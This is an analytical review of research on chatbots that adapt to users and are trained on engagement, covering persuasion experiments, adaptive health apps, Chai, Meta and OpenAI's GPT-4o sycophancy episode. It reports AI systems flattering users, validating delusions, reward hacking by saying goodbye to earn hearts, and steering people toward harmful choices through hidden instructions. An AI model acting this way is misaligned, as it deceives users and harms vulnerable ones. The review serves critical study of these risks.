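Dohnány and colleagues note that some users credit chatbots with making them happier, giving them insights without judgement and even reducing their suicidal thoughts. These users can reasonably ask why anyone else should decide how they spend their evenings, since they know their own lives better than a regulator does. Critics tend to compare the chatbot with a good friend, but the real alternative may be spending the evening alone. A diagnosis of depression doesn't take away a person's right to choose their own company, and rules designed to protect the few users who come to harm would also restrict everyone else.

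Protecting vulnerable users also has drawbacks, because a company has to identify them by inferring people's mental health from their private conversations. Mehta and colleagues warn that automatically labelling messages as delusional could stigmatise people, lead to unjustified account restrictions and increase surveillance. Someone who confides in a chatbot because it feels private may find this intrusion worse than the risk it is meant to reduce.

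The usual reply is that a system can create the preferences it then satisfies. Alice, whose assistant left her eating badly but content, would also have said in a survey that she was happy. But anyone can use this reply to dismiss any satisfied user, so it needs a limit. One reasonable test is whether the person would still approve if they knew how the system chose its messages. Mara, awake at 2 a.m., might be glad of a chatbot that remembers her sister. She might feel differently about the language app if she learned that it sends the text asking if everything is OK because people who can't sleep tend to open it.

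People's claim to be left alone is therefore a better defence of their freedom to choose a product than of hidden tactics inside it. The claim is also weaker for children and for people in an acute crisis, because their capacity to choose is in question.

### The same loop with a different goal

The invented chatbot did best by provoking people because it was scored on messages. Suppose it had the same users, memory and learning algorithm, but earned a point for each day that a user is calm. Over ten days, soothing would score 10 and provoking about 2, because provoking distresses half of the users who are still calm each day. The chatbot would therefore learn to soothe users, even though it would watch them and adapt just as closely as before.

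Designers of digital health programmes have developed the just-in-time adaptive intervention, usually a phone app that repeatedly decides whether a person needs support now and, if so, what kind. They argue that need rises and falls within hours, so weekly appointments miss most of the moments when people need support. Reminders sent on a fixed schedule miss them too, and interrupt people who are fine until they learn to ignore the reminders.

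The design has four main parts. The table applies them to an invented sleep app that Mara might have installed and to the language app she installed.

| Part | Meaning | Sleep app | Language app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision points | The times at which the system chooses whether and how to act | Every 15 minutes after midnight, if the phone is in use | Each time a reminder is due |
| Tailoring variables | The facts about the person or moment that affect the choice | Hours slept the night before, minutes on the phone, a one-tap mood rating | Afternoon or after midnight |
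| Options | The actions available | A breathing exercise, a suggestion to ring someone in the morning, a crisis line, or no message | Two reminder texts |
| Outcome | What the designers want to change | Soon: falling asleep that night. Later: sleeping better after three months | Whether she opens the message |

Decision rules connect these parts. One rule might offer Mara the breathing exercise if she has been on her phone for 20 minutes after midnight and slept less than five hours the night before. Another might keep the app silent if she has already dismissed two prompts that night. Designers can write the rules in advance or let a contextual bandit learn them from results, as in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*.

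The option of sending no message is important because a person who needs help can be unable to use it, for example while driving, and too many prompts wear people out. Three months is also too long to wait for feedback on a single message, so the app learns from an earlier result, which the designers must have reason to think leads to the three-month outcome.

Both apps might react to Mara's third sleepless night, one to get her off the phone and the other because this has proved a good time to get her attention. The comparison makes it hard to argue that adapting to a vulnerable person is wrong in itself, and even Rosenberg makes an exception for health care. Trials would have to show whether such tailoring works better than a fixed schedule.

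The difficulty is choosing the goal. Falling asleep is hard to measure, and an app that treated a dark phone screen as a sign of sleep could learn to send prompts so irritating that Mara switches the phone off and lies awake. Dohnány and colleagues call this kind of problem proxy failure, and argue that some gap always remains between what people value and what a training signal measures. In one study they cite, training chatbots to be more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and confirm users' mistaken beliefs, though nobody was trying to maximise engagement. A company's good intentions are therefore not enough, and outsiders have trouble checking them, because users can see that a chatbot remembers and adapts but usually can't see what its training rewards.

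A feedback loop that works is also easy to redirect. If an app can reliably tell when Mara is at her lowest and which words she responds to then, its developer can turn it into a sales tool by changing only the outcome it optimises for.

### Where the positions part

The disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence can address. Few people hold any of the positions in its pure form. A sceptic might accept, for instance, that chatbots sometimes amplify delusions and still think it happens very rarely. In their strong forms, the positions make these predictions:

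| Disputed point | Closed loops are a new hazard | The danger is overstated | The goal is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added influence: does adapting to a person move them more? | Yes, and the advantage grows as the system learns about them | Little, compared with a good message written for everyone | Yes, so adaptive health messages should beat fixed ones |
| Incentives: does training for engagement reward harm? | Yes, even when nobody intends it | Rarely, since harmed users complain or leave | Yes, but the same algorithm trained on well-being behaves much better |
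| Targeting: do systems single out vulnerable people? | Yes, wherever vulnerable people respond more profitably | No, vulnerable people seek out the systems | They single out whoever the goal makes worth finding, including people who need help |
| Amplification: do conversations deepen distress or delusion? | Yes, each reply feeds the next | Chatbots change the content of a crisis more than its course | Mostly in systems trained to please or to hold attention |
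| Scale: how much harm is there? | Enough to detect among heavy or vulnerable users | Close to what one would expect without chatbots | Large differences between products, in line with their goals |

If adapting to each person adds little influence, the case against closed loops loses a central premise, and so does the case for just-in-time help. A chatbot could still do harm by agreeing with everyone in the same way. If adapting does add influence, the dispute shifts to which goals companies reward their systems for meeting. Serious harm from products built around users' well-being would then be evidence against blaming the goal alone.

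## Does adapting to a person add influence?

A chatbot can adapt to Mara in three ways. It can use facts it already holds about her, such as her age and her recent move. It can respond to what she has just typed. And it can keep track of which messages worked on her, or on people like her, and send more of those.

A system can personalise its messages without learning from its interactions, but writers on persuasion often treat the two abilities as one. *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (Lachman, 2026) cites research in which personalised content was 65% more persuasive than messages from humans or from unpersonalised AI, and adds that chatbots can refine their manipulation in real time by learning from each interaction. Evidence that personalisation persuades doesn't support the claim about real-time learning.

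Experiments that test different kinds of adaptation separately suggest that using facts about a person adds little influence and learning from their responses adds a modest amount. They suggest that conversation adds a good deal, though perhaps not because it adapts to the person.

### Facts about the person

The largest test, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to change their minds, then rated the statement again. The average chat lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

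Some of the models received the participant's first rating and a written explanation of it. For others, the researchers used this information and nine other facts, such as age, gender and party, to train the model or to choose among its replies. Across these methods, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points, and no single method added more than 1 point. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it only to be persuasive.

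The figure may be so small because the unpersonalised models could also adapt to the person during the conversation. Anyone who argues about immigration for nine minutes reveals something about their views, and a model can respond to that without a profile. The experiment measured what a profile adds to a conversation, which could be less than what it adds to a leaflet.

Two other studies found more evidence that adapting to a person adds influence. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, matched ChatGPT's messages to people's personality or political ideology. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, the matched messages did better on ratings of persuasiveness and on people's willingness to pay or donate. The ratings are weaker evidence than willingness to pay or donate, since people can call an advert persuasive without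 changing their minds. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had people debate either another person or GPT-4, and GPT-4 had the clearest advantage when it knew basic facts about its opponent. But the main comparison was with human debaters, who differ from GPT-4 in many ways besides access to a profile.

The result from Hackenburg and colleagues deserves the most weight on political opinions because the study used a very large sample and tested several methods of personalisation. It is weaker evidence about shopping or health, where personality may matter more.

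### Five days of relationship advice

Arguing about politics with a stranger is also very different from confiding in the same chatbot every day. In a study at Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues tested something closer to daily confiding. They analysed 4,960 conversations from 992 people, who each talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The topics included personal boundaries, an old hurt and a difficult conversation the participant needed to have with someone.

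The researchers randomly assigned people to a control chatbot that started afresh every day, a memory chatbot that had a summary of earlier sessions, or a survey chatbot that had a summary of their answers to a questionnaire about personality, values, work and recent life events.

Most of the changes over the five days occurred in all three groups. Participants' closeness to the chatbot rose by about 0.15 points a day on a seven-point scale, with no detectable difference between the groups. Participants also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, described their conversations as more intimate, and became more willing to act on its advice. Repeated use explains these changes better than personalisation does. Some of the change may not come from the chatbot at all, since the study had no group without one and people may answer differently when they fill in the same survey every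 day.

Personalisation initially made people less willing to act on a chatbot's advice. After the first session, willingness was lower by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale in the memory group and by 0.39 in the survey group. The memory chatbot had no earlier sessions to draw on yet, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off. The survey group caught up over the following days.

Memory may also have affected how much people disclosed. The researchers counted the feelings, opinions, experiences and facts that participants shared about themselves. The count averaged 3.34 in the memory group and 3.04 in the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. It also rose faster from day to day in the memory group, but participants' own ratings of how much they had revealed did not differ between groups. If the effect is real, memory could strengthen a closed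 loop indirectly, by getting people to supply more of the information the system uses.

At the end of the study, participants earned money for thinking of uses for a paperclip and could copy suggestions from an AI assistant. Half of the suggestions were impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. Neither personalised group accepted more impossible suggestions than the control group, though the memory group accepted about 0.5 more plausible ones on average. Participants in the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those in the survey group did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts.

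These chatbots were instructed to help people think through a topic and had no goal of persuading them or keeping them talking. In a pilot with 119 people, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so the researchers changed the instructions for all three versions to prevent this. The change was right for the participants, but it removed a behaviour that a harmful feedback loop might reinforce. The study is therefore weak evidence about personalised chatbots that are rewarded for engagement.

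The study is also weak evidence about vulnerable users. About a quarter of the sample reported a long-term health condition or disability, and the questionnaire asked about recent job loss, separation, serious illness and starting therapy. Some participants were presumably going through a bad time, but the paper gives no separate results for them. All participants were adults who had committed to five daily sessions, which might deter someone in an acute crisis.

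### Warmth had more effect than memory

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomised whether each participant's chatbot could see their earlier conversations and how hard it tried to form a relationship, for example by joking, expressing emotion or confiding in the user. To control how hard it tried, they identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with such behaviour and added or subtracted it in different amounts, producing five versions from cold and formal to effusive.

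Participants clearly noticed when the chatbot had a memory, but the memory had no detectable effect on how engaging or likeable they found the chatbot, or on their emotional and social health. On a 100-point scale from seeing the chatbot as a tool to seeing it as a friend, memory moved participants about 3 points towards "friend". The warm versions moved them 14 points in that direction compared with the cold ones.

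Warmth also made people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points keener on AI companionship in future. Both effects peaked at moderate warmth, and the most effusive version put people off. The pleasure also wore off, with people rating the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Four weeks of warmth did not measurably improve their mental health.

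In 23% of participants, the researchers found a pattern of wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when the warm conversations were about emotional matters. The classification is based on trends in people's ratings over a month and falls well short of a diagnosis of addiction.

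A chatbot can make people attached to it by being warm to everyone in the same way. Among chatbots with no memory, warm ones seemed about 13 points more personalised to users than less warm ones. Removing a companion chatbot's memory would probably do little to reduce attachment if its manner stayed the same.

### Conversation compared with a fixed message

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared talking to a model with reading a fixed 200-word argument written by the same model. Conversation moved opinions 2.94 points further than the argument with GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.60 points further with GPT-4.5 (52% more). A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

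This is good evidence that conversation persuades better than a short text, although some smaller studies found otherwise. It is weaker evidence that conversation persuades better because it adapts to the person. A nine-minute conversation can include many more arguments than a 200-word text, and models that made more checkable claims were generally more persuasive. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across the experiments' conditions. A longer fixed text might remove much of the difference.

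An AI agent can also use conversation to pursue a goal hidden from the user. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary dilemmas about purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with one of three AI agents, and rated them again. The first agent tried to help, the second had secret instructions to promote a harmful option, and the third had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics for carrying them out.

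In the personal dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative agent and 13% with the helpful one. In the financial dilemmas, the manipulative agents reached about 60%. The paper gives both 28.3% and 35.8% for the helpful agent, but either figure is far below 60%. The list of tactics made no clear difference, and most participants rated the manipulative agents as helpful. In a newer experiment with 488 people, reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), a manipulative agent also shifted beliefs, but far less when the interface exposed what it was doing.

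These experiments make Rosenberg's fear of an AI salesman more plausible, since giving a model a hidden goal was enough for it to steer many people towards a bad choice. But every agent could adapt its replies, so we can't tell from these experiments how well an equally dishonest fixed message would have worked. The dilemmas in the Sabour experiment were also hypothetical, and the researchers excluded people whose health might make them vulnerable to distress.

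### Learning which replies work

A closed loop also has to learn from people's reactions. Hackenburg and colleagues built part of such a loop. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one with the largest predicted shift.

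Selecting for persuasion added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of open models, which anyone can download and modify. It raised one small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. For commercial models, which companies had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.63 points. It also made the open models slightly less accurate, although nobody had rewarded false claims.

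The reward model learned which replies tend to work on people at a given point in a conversation. For the open models, the gain from using it was about five times the average gain from personalisation. This suggests that a company could gain more influence by learning from all its users at once than by keeping a file on each of them. But the reward model was trained in advance and did not keep learning about a particular person from week to week.

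### Health messages that adapt

Trials of health apps come closer to a full feedback loop because the algorithm keeps learning from the people it is meant to influence. Researchers can also run these trials for months because the apps are meant to help people.

HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks, is a well-known example, but its early results provide little evidence about learning. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes the first trial, in which 37 adults used the app for 42 days. Up to five times a day, the app decided at random whether to send a suggestion suited to the user's circumstances. Sending one raised step counts by 24% compared with sending nothing, according to *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*, but the effect was strongest at the start and did not last. This shows that timely suggestions can increase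 walking, at least temporarily.

*Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes a later version that did learn. Its first eight users took on average 125 more steps in the half hour after each decision than in their week without suggestions. There was no control group, so the improvement could simply reflect the novelty of the app.

Three randomised trials used an algorithm that learned which messages to send:

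- REINFORCE sent daily texts to people with diabetes and measured whether they took their pills, using bottles that record each opening. Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) report it in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*.
- DIAMANTE encouraged people with diabetes and symptoms of depression to walk more. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) report it in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*.
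- PEARL did the same for Fitbit users who were not very active. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025) report it in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*.

| Trial | People analysed | What the comparison group received | Result for learned messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE (Lauffenburger and colleagues) | 60 | No messages | Adherence 13.6 percentage points higher over six months |
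| DIAMANTE (Aguilera and colleagues) | 168 | Random messages from the same collection | Daily steps up 19% over 24 weeks, against 1.6% |
| PEARL (Lee and colleagues) | 7,711 | Messages chosen by fixed rules from a survey | 238 more steps a day in the first month, 135 in the second |

REINFORCE has an impressive result, but it compared messages chosen by a learning algorithm with no messages at all, so ordinary reminders might have done just as well. *NudgeRank* (2024) has the same problem. It reports that 84,764 users of a health app who received personalised messages walked 6.17% more than users who received none.

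DIAMANTE is a better comparison, and it is especially relevant here because its participants had symptoms of depression. But the group that received messages chosen by the algorithm started from a lower level. According to the researchers' model, it went from about 3,200 steps a day to 3,800, while the group with random messages went from 3,700 to just under 3,760. The two groups therefore finished at nearly the same level, and some of the first group's apparent gain may be a return towards normal after a low start. The algorithm also skipped messages much less often than random selection did, so its users received more messages as well as better-chosen ones.

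PEARL comes closest to a direct test. It compared four groups, one of which received no messages. The other three received messages from the same set of 155 texts. One group got texts picked at random, another got texts matched to participants' answers to a survey about obstacles to exercise, and the third got texts chosen by an algorithm that learned what to send.

The survey-based messages did no better than random ones, and neither did detectably better than sending no messages. The learned messages beat the survey-based ones by 238 steps a day in the first month, which is a couple of minutes' walk and about 4% of what participants had been walking before the trial. In the second month, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the main test, the advantage fell to 135 steps a day and was no longer statistically significant.

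Some adaptive systems show no gain. In *Personalization Paradox in Behavior Change Apps* (2021), an algorithm chose whether to show users people more active or less active than themselves. Average step counts fell slightly, both for these users and for those who saw random comparisons.

The small gains weaken both the claim that closed loops have great power over users and the hope of using them to offer help at the right moment. The gains are hard to dismiss entirely, because PEARL found that learning had an effect where a profile had none. But its algorithm could only choose among prepared texts and delivery times. These trials did not test a system that writes its own messages and holds a conversation, which would have far more options to try.

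### How a small average can hide large effects

A small average effect can mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. Suppose that personalisation has no effect on 980 people out of 1,000 and moves the other 20 by 20 points on a 100-point scale. The average effect is then:

(980 × 0 + 20 × 20) ÷ 1,000 = 0.4 points

Hackenburg and colleagues found almost exactly that for personalisation. Their result doesn't show that such a group exists, but the average can't rule it out.

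The spread of the ratings would barely reveal the 20 strongly affected people. If the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary, is normally 25 points, those 20 people would raise it only to about 25.2. Researchers also can't identify them individually, because each participant gets either the personalised version or the other one, and nobody sees how the same person would have responded to the version they didn't get.

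Opposite reactions can also cancel out in an average. The figures from Akbulut and colleagues imply that the daily change in closeness had a standard deviation of about 0.35 between people, more than twice the average rise of 0.15. If the changes follow a bell curve, about a third of participants felt less close to the chatbot as the days went by, while one in six grew closer by at least half a step a day. These were reactions to repeated use, but reactions to personalisation may show some of this variation too.

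Several trials contain hints about who reacts most. In REINFORCE, the messages raised adherence by more than 30 points among patients with moderately high blood sugar and had no detectable effect on those with the highest. In DIAMANTE, patients from public clinics gained more than people who signed up online. Sabour and colleagues found that participants with lower self-esteem made more harmful financial choices. These findings are all tentative. REINFORCE had only 60 patients to divide into groups, and when researchers compare enough groups, some will differ by chance.

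A trial would need far fewer participants if it recruited people thought to be at risk. Suppose all 20 strongly affected people in the example belong to an identifiable group of 100, such as people with severe insomnia. The average effect in that group is 4 points. For an 80% chance of detecting it, a trial would need roughly 650 such people in each arm, compared with more than 60,000 in each arm to detect the 0.4-point average in the general population. Researchers understandably avoid exposing vulnerable people to manipulative systems, but as a result they know least about the group that is most important to study.

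### An experiment that would decide the point

A decisive trial would compare a full feedback loop with the same messages sent to people they weren't written for. It could use a harmless goal, such as getting people who sleep badly to put their phones away earlier. In one arm, a language model would write messages for each person and learn from that person's responses over two or three months. Each person in the other arm would be paired with someone in the first and receive that partner's messages on the same days and at the same times, with names and other obvious personal details removed.

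Both arms would then get the same number of messages, of the same length and quality, but only one arm's messages would adapt to the reader. If people in that arm put their phones away much earlier, adaptation would be the reason. The writing would explain the results if both arms did equally well.

Swapping messages this way doesn't work for live conversation, because replies meant for someone else would make no sense. Instead, the study could add two more groups that talk to the same chatbot for the same length of time, with the chatbot learning from each user's earlier reactions in only one group.

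The trial would need enough people with depression, recent bereavement or severe insomnia to analyse them separately, and researchers would need to name those groups before it began. They would also need to keep measuring after the novelty had worn off, since the effects in HeartSteps and PEARL shrank within weeks. Companies that test versions of their products on millions of users could run a similar trial fairly easily. Even a positive result would not show whether a feedback loop can push people towards things that harm them as easily as it helps them do what they already want to do.

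## Does training for engagement reward harmful behaviour?

The invented chatbot learned to distress its users because distressed users sent more messages. Chai, Meta and OpenAI have each described what happened when they used real people's reactions to shape a chatbot. Users responded well by the measures the companies chose, but two of the chatbots also got worse in ways those measures missed. None of the companies said in these accounts whether users were worse off afterwards. The evidence is therefore much better on how engagement training changes a chatbot than on how the resulting chatbot affects people.

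### Choosing the reply that keeps people talking

Chai is an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the app used people's behaviour to pick each reply. A language model with extra training on novels and other literature wrote four possible replies to every message. A reward model scored them, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score. This process did not change the language model's weights.

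Training the reward model required millions of examples of good and bad replies. Paying people to label them would have been slow, so the researchers inferred the labels from users' behaviour. One set of labels marked a reply as good if the user kept talking and bad if it came just before the user stopped. Another marked a reply as bad if the user pressed the button to request a different one. The researchers also tried star ratings, but 84% were the top mark, and a reward model that predicted top marks barely lengthened conversations.

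According to the paper's summary, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention, the share of users who come back, by more than 30%. These two figures don't belong to the same test. In a month-long comparison, the researchers gave each version of the reward model to a separate group of new users and compared the results with a chatbot that had no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
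|---|---|---|
| The user will carry on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three versions, the one that made conversations longest brought back the fewest users. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points, so the gap between 12% and 25% is probably real. People may keep typing to a chatbot because it has misunderstood them. A reply that users don't want to replace is more likely to be a good one. Conversation length also depends on factors other than the wording of replies, since adding a one-second delay before each reply shortened conversations by 3%.

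The percentages are relative, so if 10 in 100 users would have been active on day 30 anyway, 13 would be active with the best version. The paper is also unfinished, with "X%" in place of some results. Still, different chatbots did best on two measures of engagement, which is a reason not to treat engagement as one thing. Neither measure distinguishes satisfied users from dependent ones, because both groups would be back on day 30.

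### Advertisements trained on clicks

Chai's reward model only chose among finished replies, whereas Meta has used people's clicks to change a model that writes advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that suggests new wordings for an advertiser's text. Facebook advertisers often run several wordings of an ad with the same picture and target audience. The researchers paired these wordings, marked the one that drew more clicks per view as better, and trained a reward model on the pairs. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the writing model to produce text that the reward model scored highly. They had to add a length penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long.

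For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either this model, called AdLlama, or one trained to imitate a set of curated ads. Advertisers with AdLlama got 6.7% more clicks per view. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time, so the evidence is decent but not overwhelming. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their ads, which suggests they liked what the model wrote.

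AdLlama involved a feedback loop through training, but it wasn't adaptive messaging. It wrote ads for an audience rather than an individual, and advertisers could edit or ignore its suggestions. The experiment does show that a company can use the clicks of a very large number of people to train a model to write ads that get more clicks.

AdLlama's researchers wanted to increase purchases, but these were too rare and erratic to train on, so they settled for clicks. Kuaishou's engineers had avoided this kind of training because they feared it would lead to made-up details. A rise in clicks can't show whether AdLlama's ads were clearer or just more tempting.

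### Training a chatbot on hearts

Meta has applied much the same method to its chatbot, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) first looked for a reaction that was common enough to learn from, clearly positive and linked to long-term satisfaction. They chose the heart that users can add to a reply by pressing and holding the reply.

To check the link, they compared users' reactions on the first day with whether those users were still active in their second week. If the share of replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, which is the difference between a 50% chance of staying and a chance of about 52%. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and the same increase in thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a product are presumably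 more likely both to give hearts and to return.

Next, the researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so they assembled a million examples in which one in ten had a heart. The model took up to ten turns of conversation as input and estimated the chance that the latest reply would earn a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated closely (0.95) with how many hearts each version had received.

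It had two weaknesses that matter for vulnerable users. It was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the data hardly helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to counteract this.

Finally, the researchers trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts. In all three, a reward model for helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and one for safety had 0.3. During training, the chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, and the update moved it towards the highest-scoring one. The researchers then released the versions to random groups of users, with at least a million prompts for each.

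| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0.1% of replies | For comparison | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | Up 9.7% | Down 4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | Up 28% | Down 16% | 2.8% |

The safety score, like the helpfulness score, came from pre-release tests, and it fell by a similar amount in both heart-trained versions. The claim in the paper's introduction of increases of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety" seems generous. The increase is also small in absolute terms, from 1 reply in 1,000 to about 1.3. Even if hearts caused people to stay, a change that small would barely affect retention.

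The clearest change was in tone, with the heart-trained chatbots being more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. The number of hearts grew most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which are also uses likely to attract lonely people.

The aggressive version also began ending conversations with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" In one case, it said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The model learned to say goodbye but not how to make a chat pleasant. Engineers call this reward hacking: raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

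Meta's chatbot, trained on hearts, ended conversations too early and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Critics of engagement training usually expect it to make chatbots prolong conversations. Hearts didn't reward the chatbot for keeping people talking, but a reward for the user's next message might well have done so. Whether training made conversations too short or too long depended on a quirk of the signal that nobody had planned for.

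Some of the changes may have been improvements. In one example, a user says they are having a bad day. The baseline reply ends with a question about what is on their mind. The reply that the reward model ranked higher includes reassurance that hard times pass and a list of places to get help.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta's researchers spotted the goodbyes during a test, but OpenAI released its best-known failure to everyone. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI said the new version went beyond flattery to validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. Critics of closed loops fear similar effects on vulnerable users.

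Besides the ratings, the update included new ways of using memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests). OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this was common.

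The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before release, and a small group of users liked the new version when they tried it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to measure this. It gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds a detail that OpenAI's account leaves out. Engineers had made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version the company called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH did too much to keep conversations going and validate the user. By then, the daily or weekly return rate had become an important measure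 inside the company.

If the employees are right, two feedback loops pushed the model in the same direction. Training rewarded replies that users liked, and product testing then favoured a version that users came back to. No one can separate the two effects using the public accounts. OpenAI's teams blamed training and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

Almost as soon as the update was public, users complained that ChatGPT was praising them too much. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. This lends some support to the sceptics' prediction that bad behaviour drives users to complain. But the people in the trial had liked the same model, and the loudest complaints were about flattery obvious enough to mock. Complaints got rid of this obvious flattery much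 faster than the milder kind. The restored version, from late March, was also too sycophantic, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and it became the default again for hundreds of millions of people.

### People like being agreed with

OpenAI's experience raises the question of whether users generally reward replies that are bad for them. For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

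In one of these experiments, described in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, 800 people recalled a real conflict, such as leaving someone out or interfering in somebody else's business, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of them got a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified. On seven-point scales, these participants were about one point more convinced than the others that they had been right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the quality of the replies 9% higher, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

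The participants didn't seem to notice the flattery. They called the sycophantic chatbot objective and fair about as often as they did the other chatbot. If people can't tell that a chatbot is taking their side, the company can't learn about it from their ratings.

These numbers have two limitations. The other chatbot was instructed to treat the participant's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so the experiment compared flattery with criticism. People might like a tactful response, somewhere between the two, just as much as flattery. The researchers also measured only whether people said they would return, which is easier than actually returning.

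Even a slight preference for flattery can have a large effect once a company selects for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five of a chatbot's candidate replies is flattering, and that users give a thumbs-up to 11% of flattering replies and 10% of candid ones. A reward model that has learned this difference, and nothing else, will pick a flattering reply whenever at least one of the four candidates is flattering. The chance of that is:

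1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

Users would then see flattery three times as often as before, though they preferred it by only one percentage point. Real replies differ in many other ways, which would reduce this effect. A company can also add a reward that counteracts it, but OpenAI accidentally weakened the one it had.

Evidence from real conversations is consistent with the experiments. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might be undermining people's judgement or control over their lives. In some worrying conversations, Claude emphatically agreed with users who believed that others were persecuting them, or wrote complete personal messages that users seemed to send word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were considerably more common when people discussed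 relationships or lifestyle.

Conversations with more potential for this kind of harm received higher approval ratings from users. A company that trained on those ratings without correcting for this could therefore reward the replies with the most potential for harm. But the finding is a correlation, and the researchers say only that it may point to a conflict between what people like now and what is good for them later. People who bring a personal crisis to a chatbot may also be more grateful for any answer than people who want help with a spreadsheet.

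### Chatbots that object when the user leaves

Companion chatbots offer a more direct way to test whether manipulation increases engagement, because many people say goodbye to them, which signals that the user is about to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found a farewell in 12% to 23% of real conversations from two chatbot services and an earlier study. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

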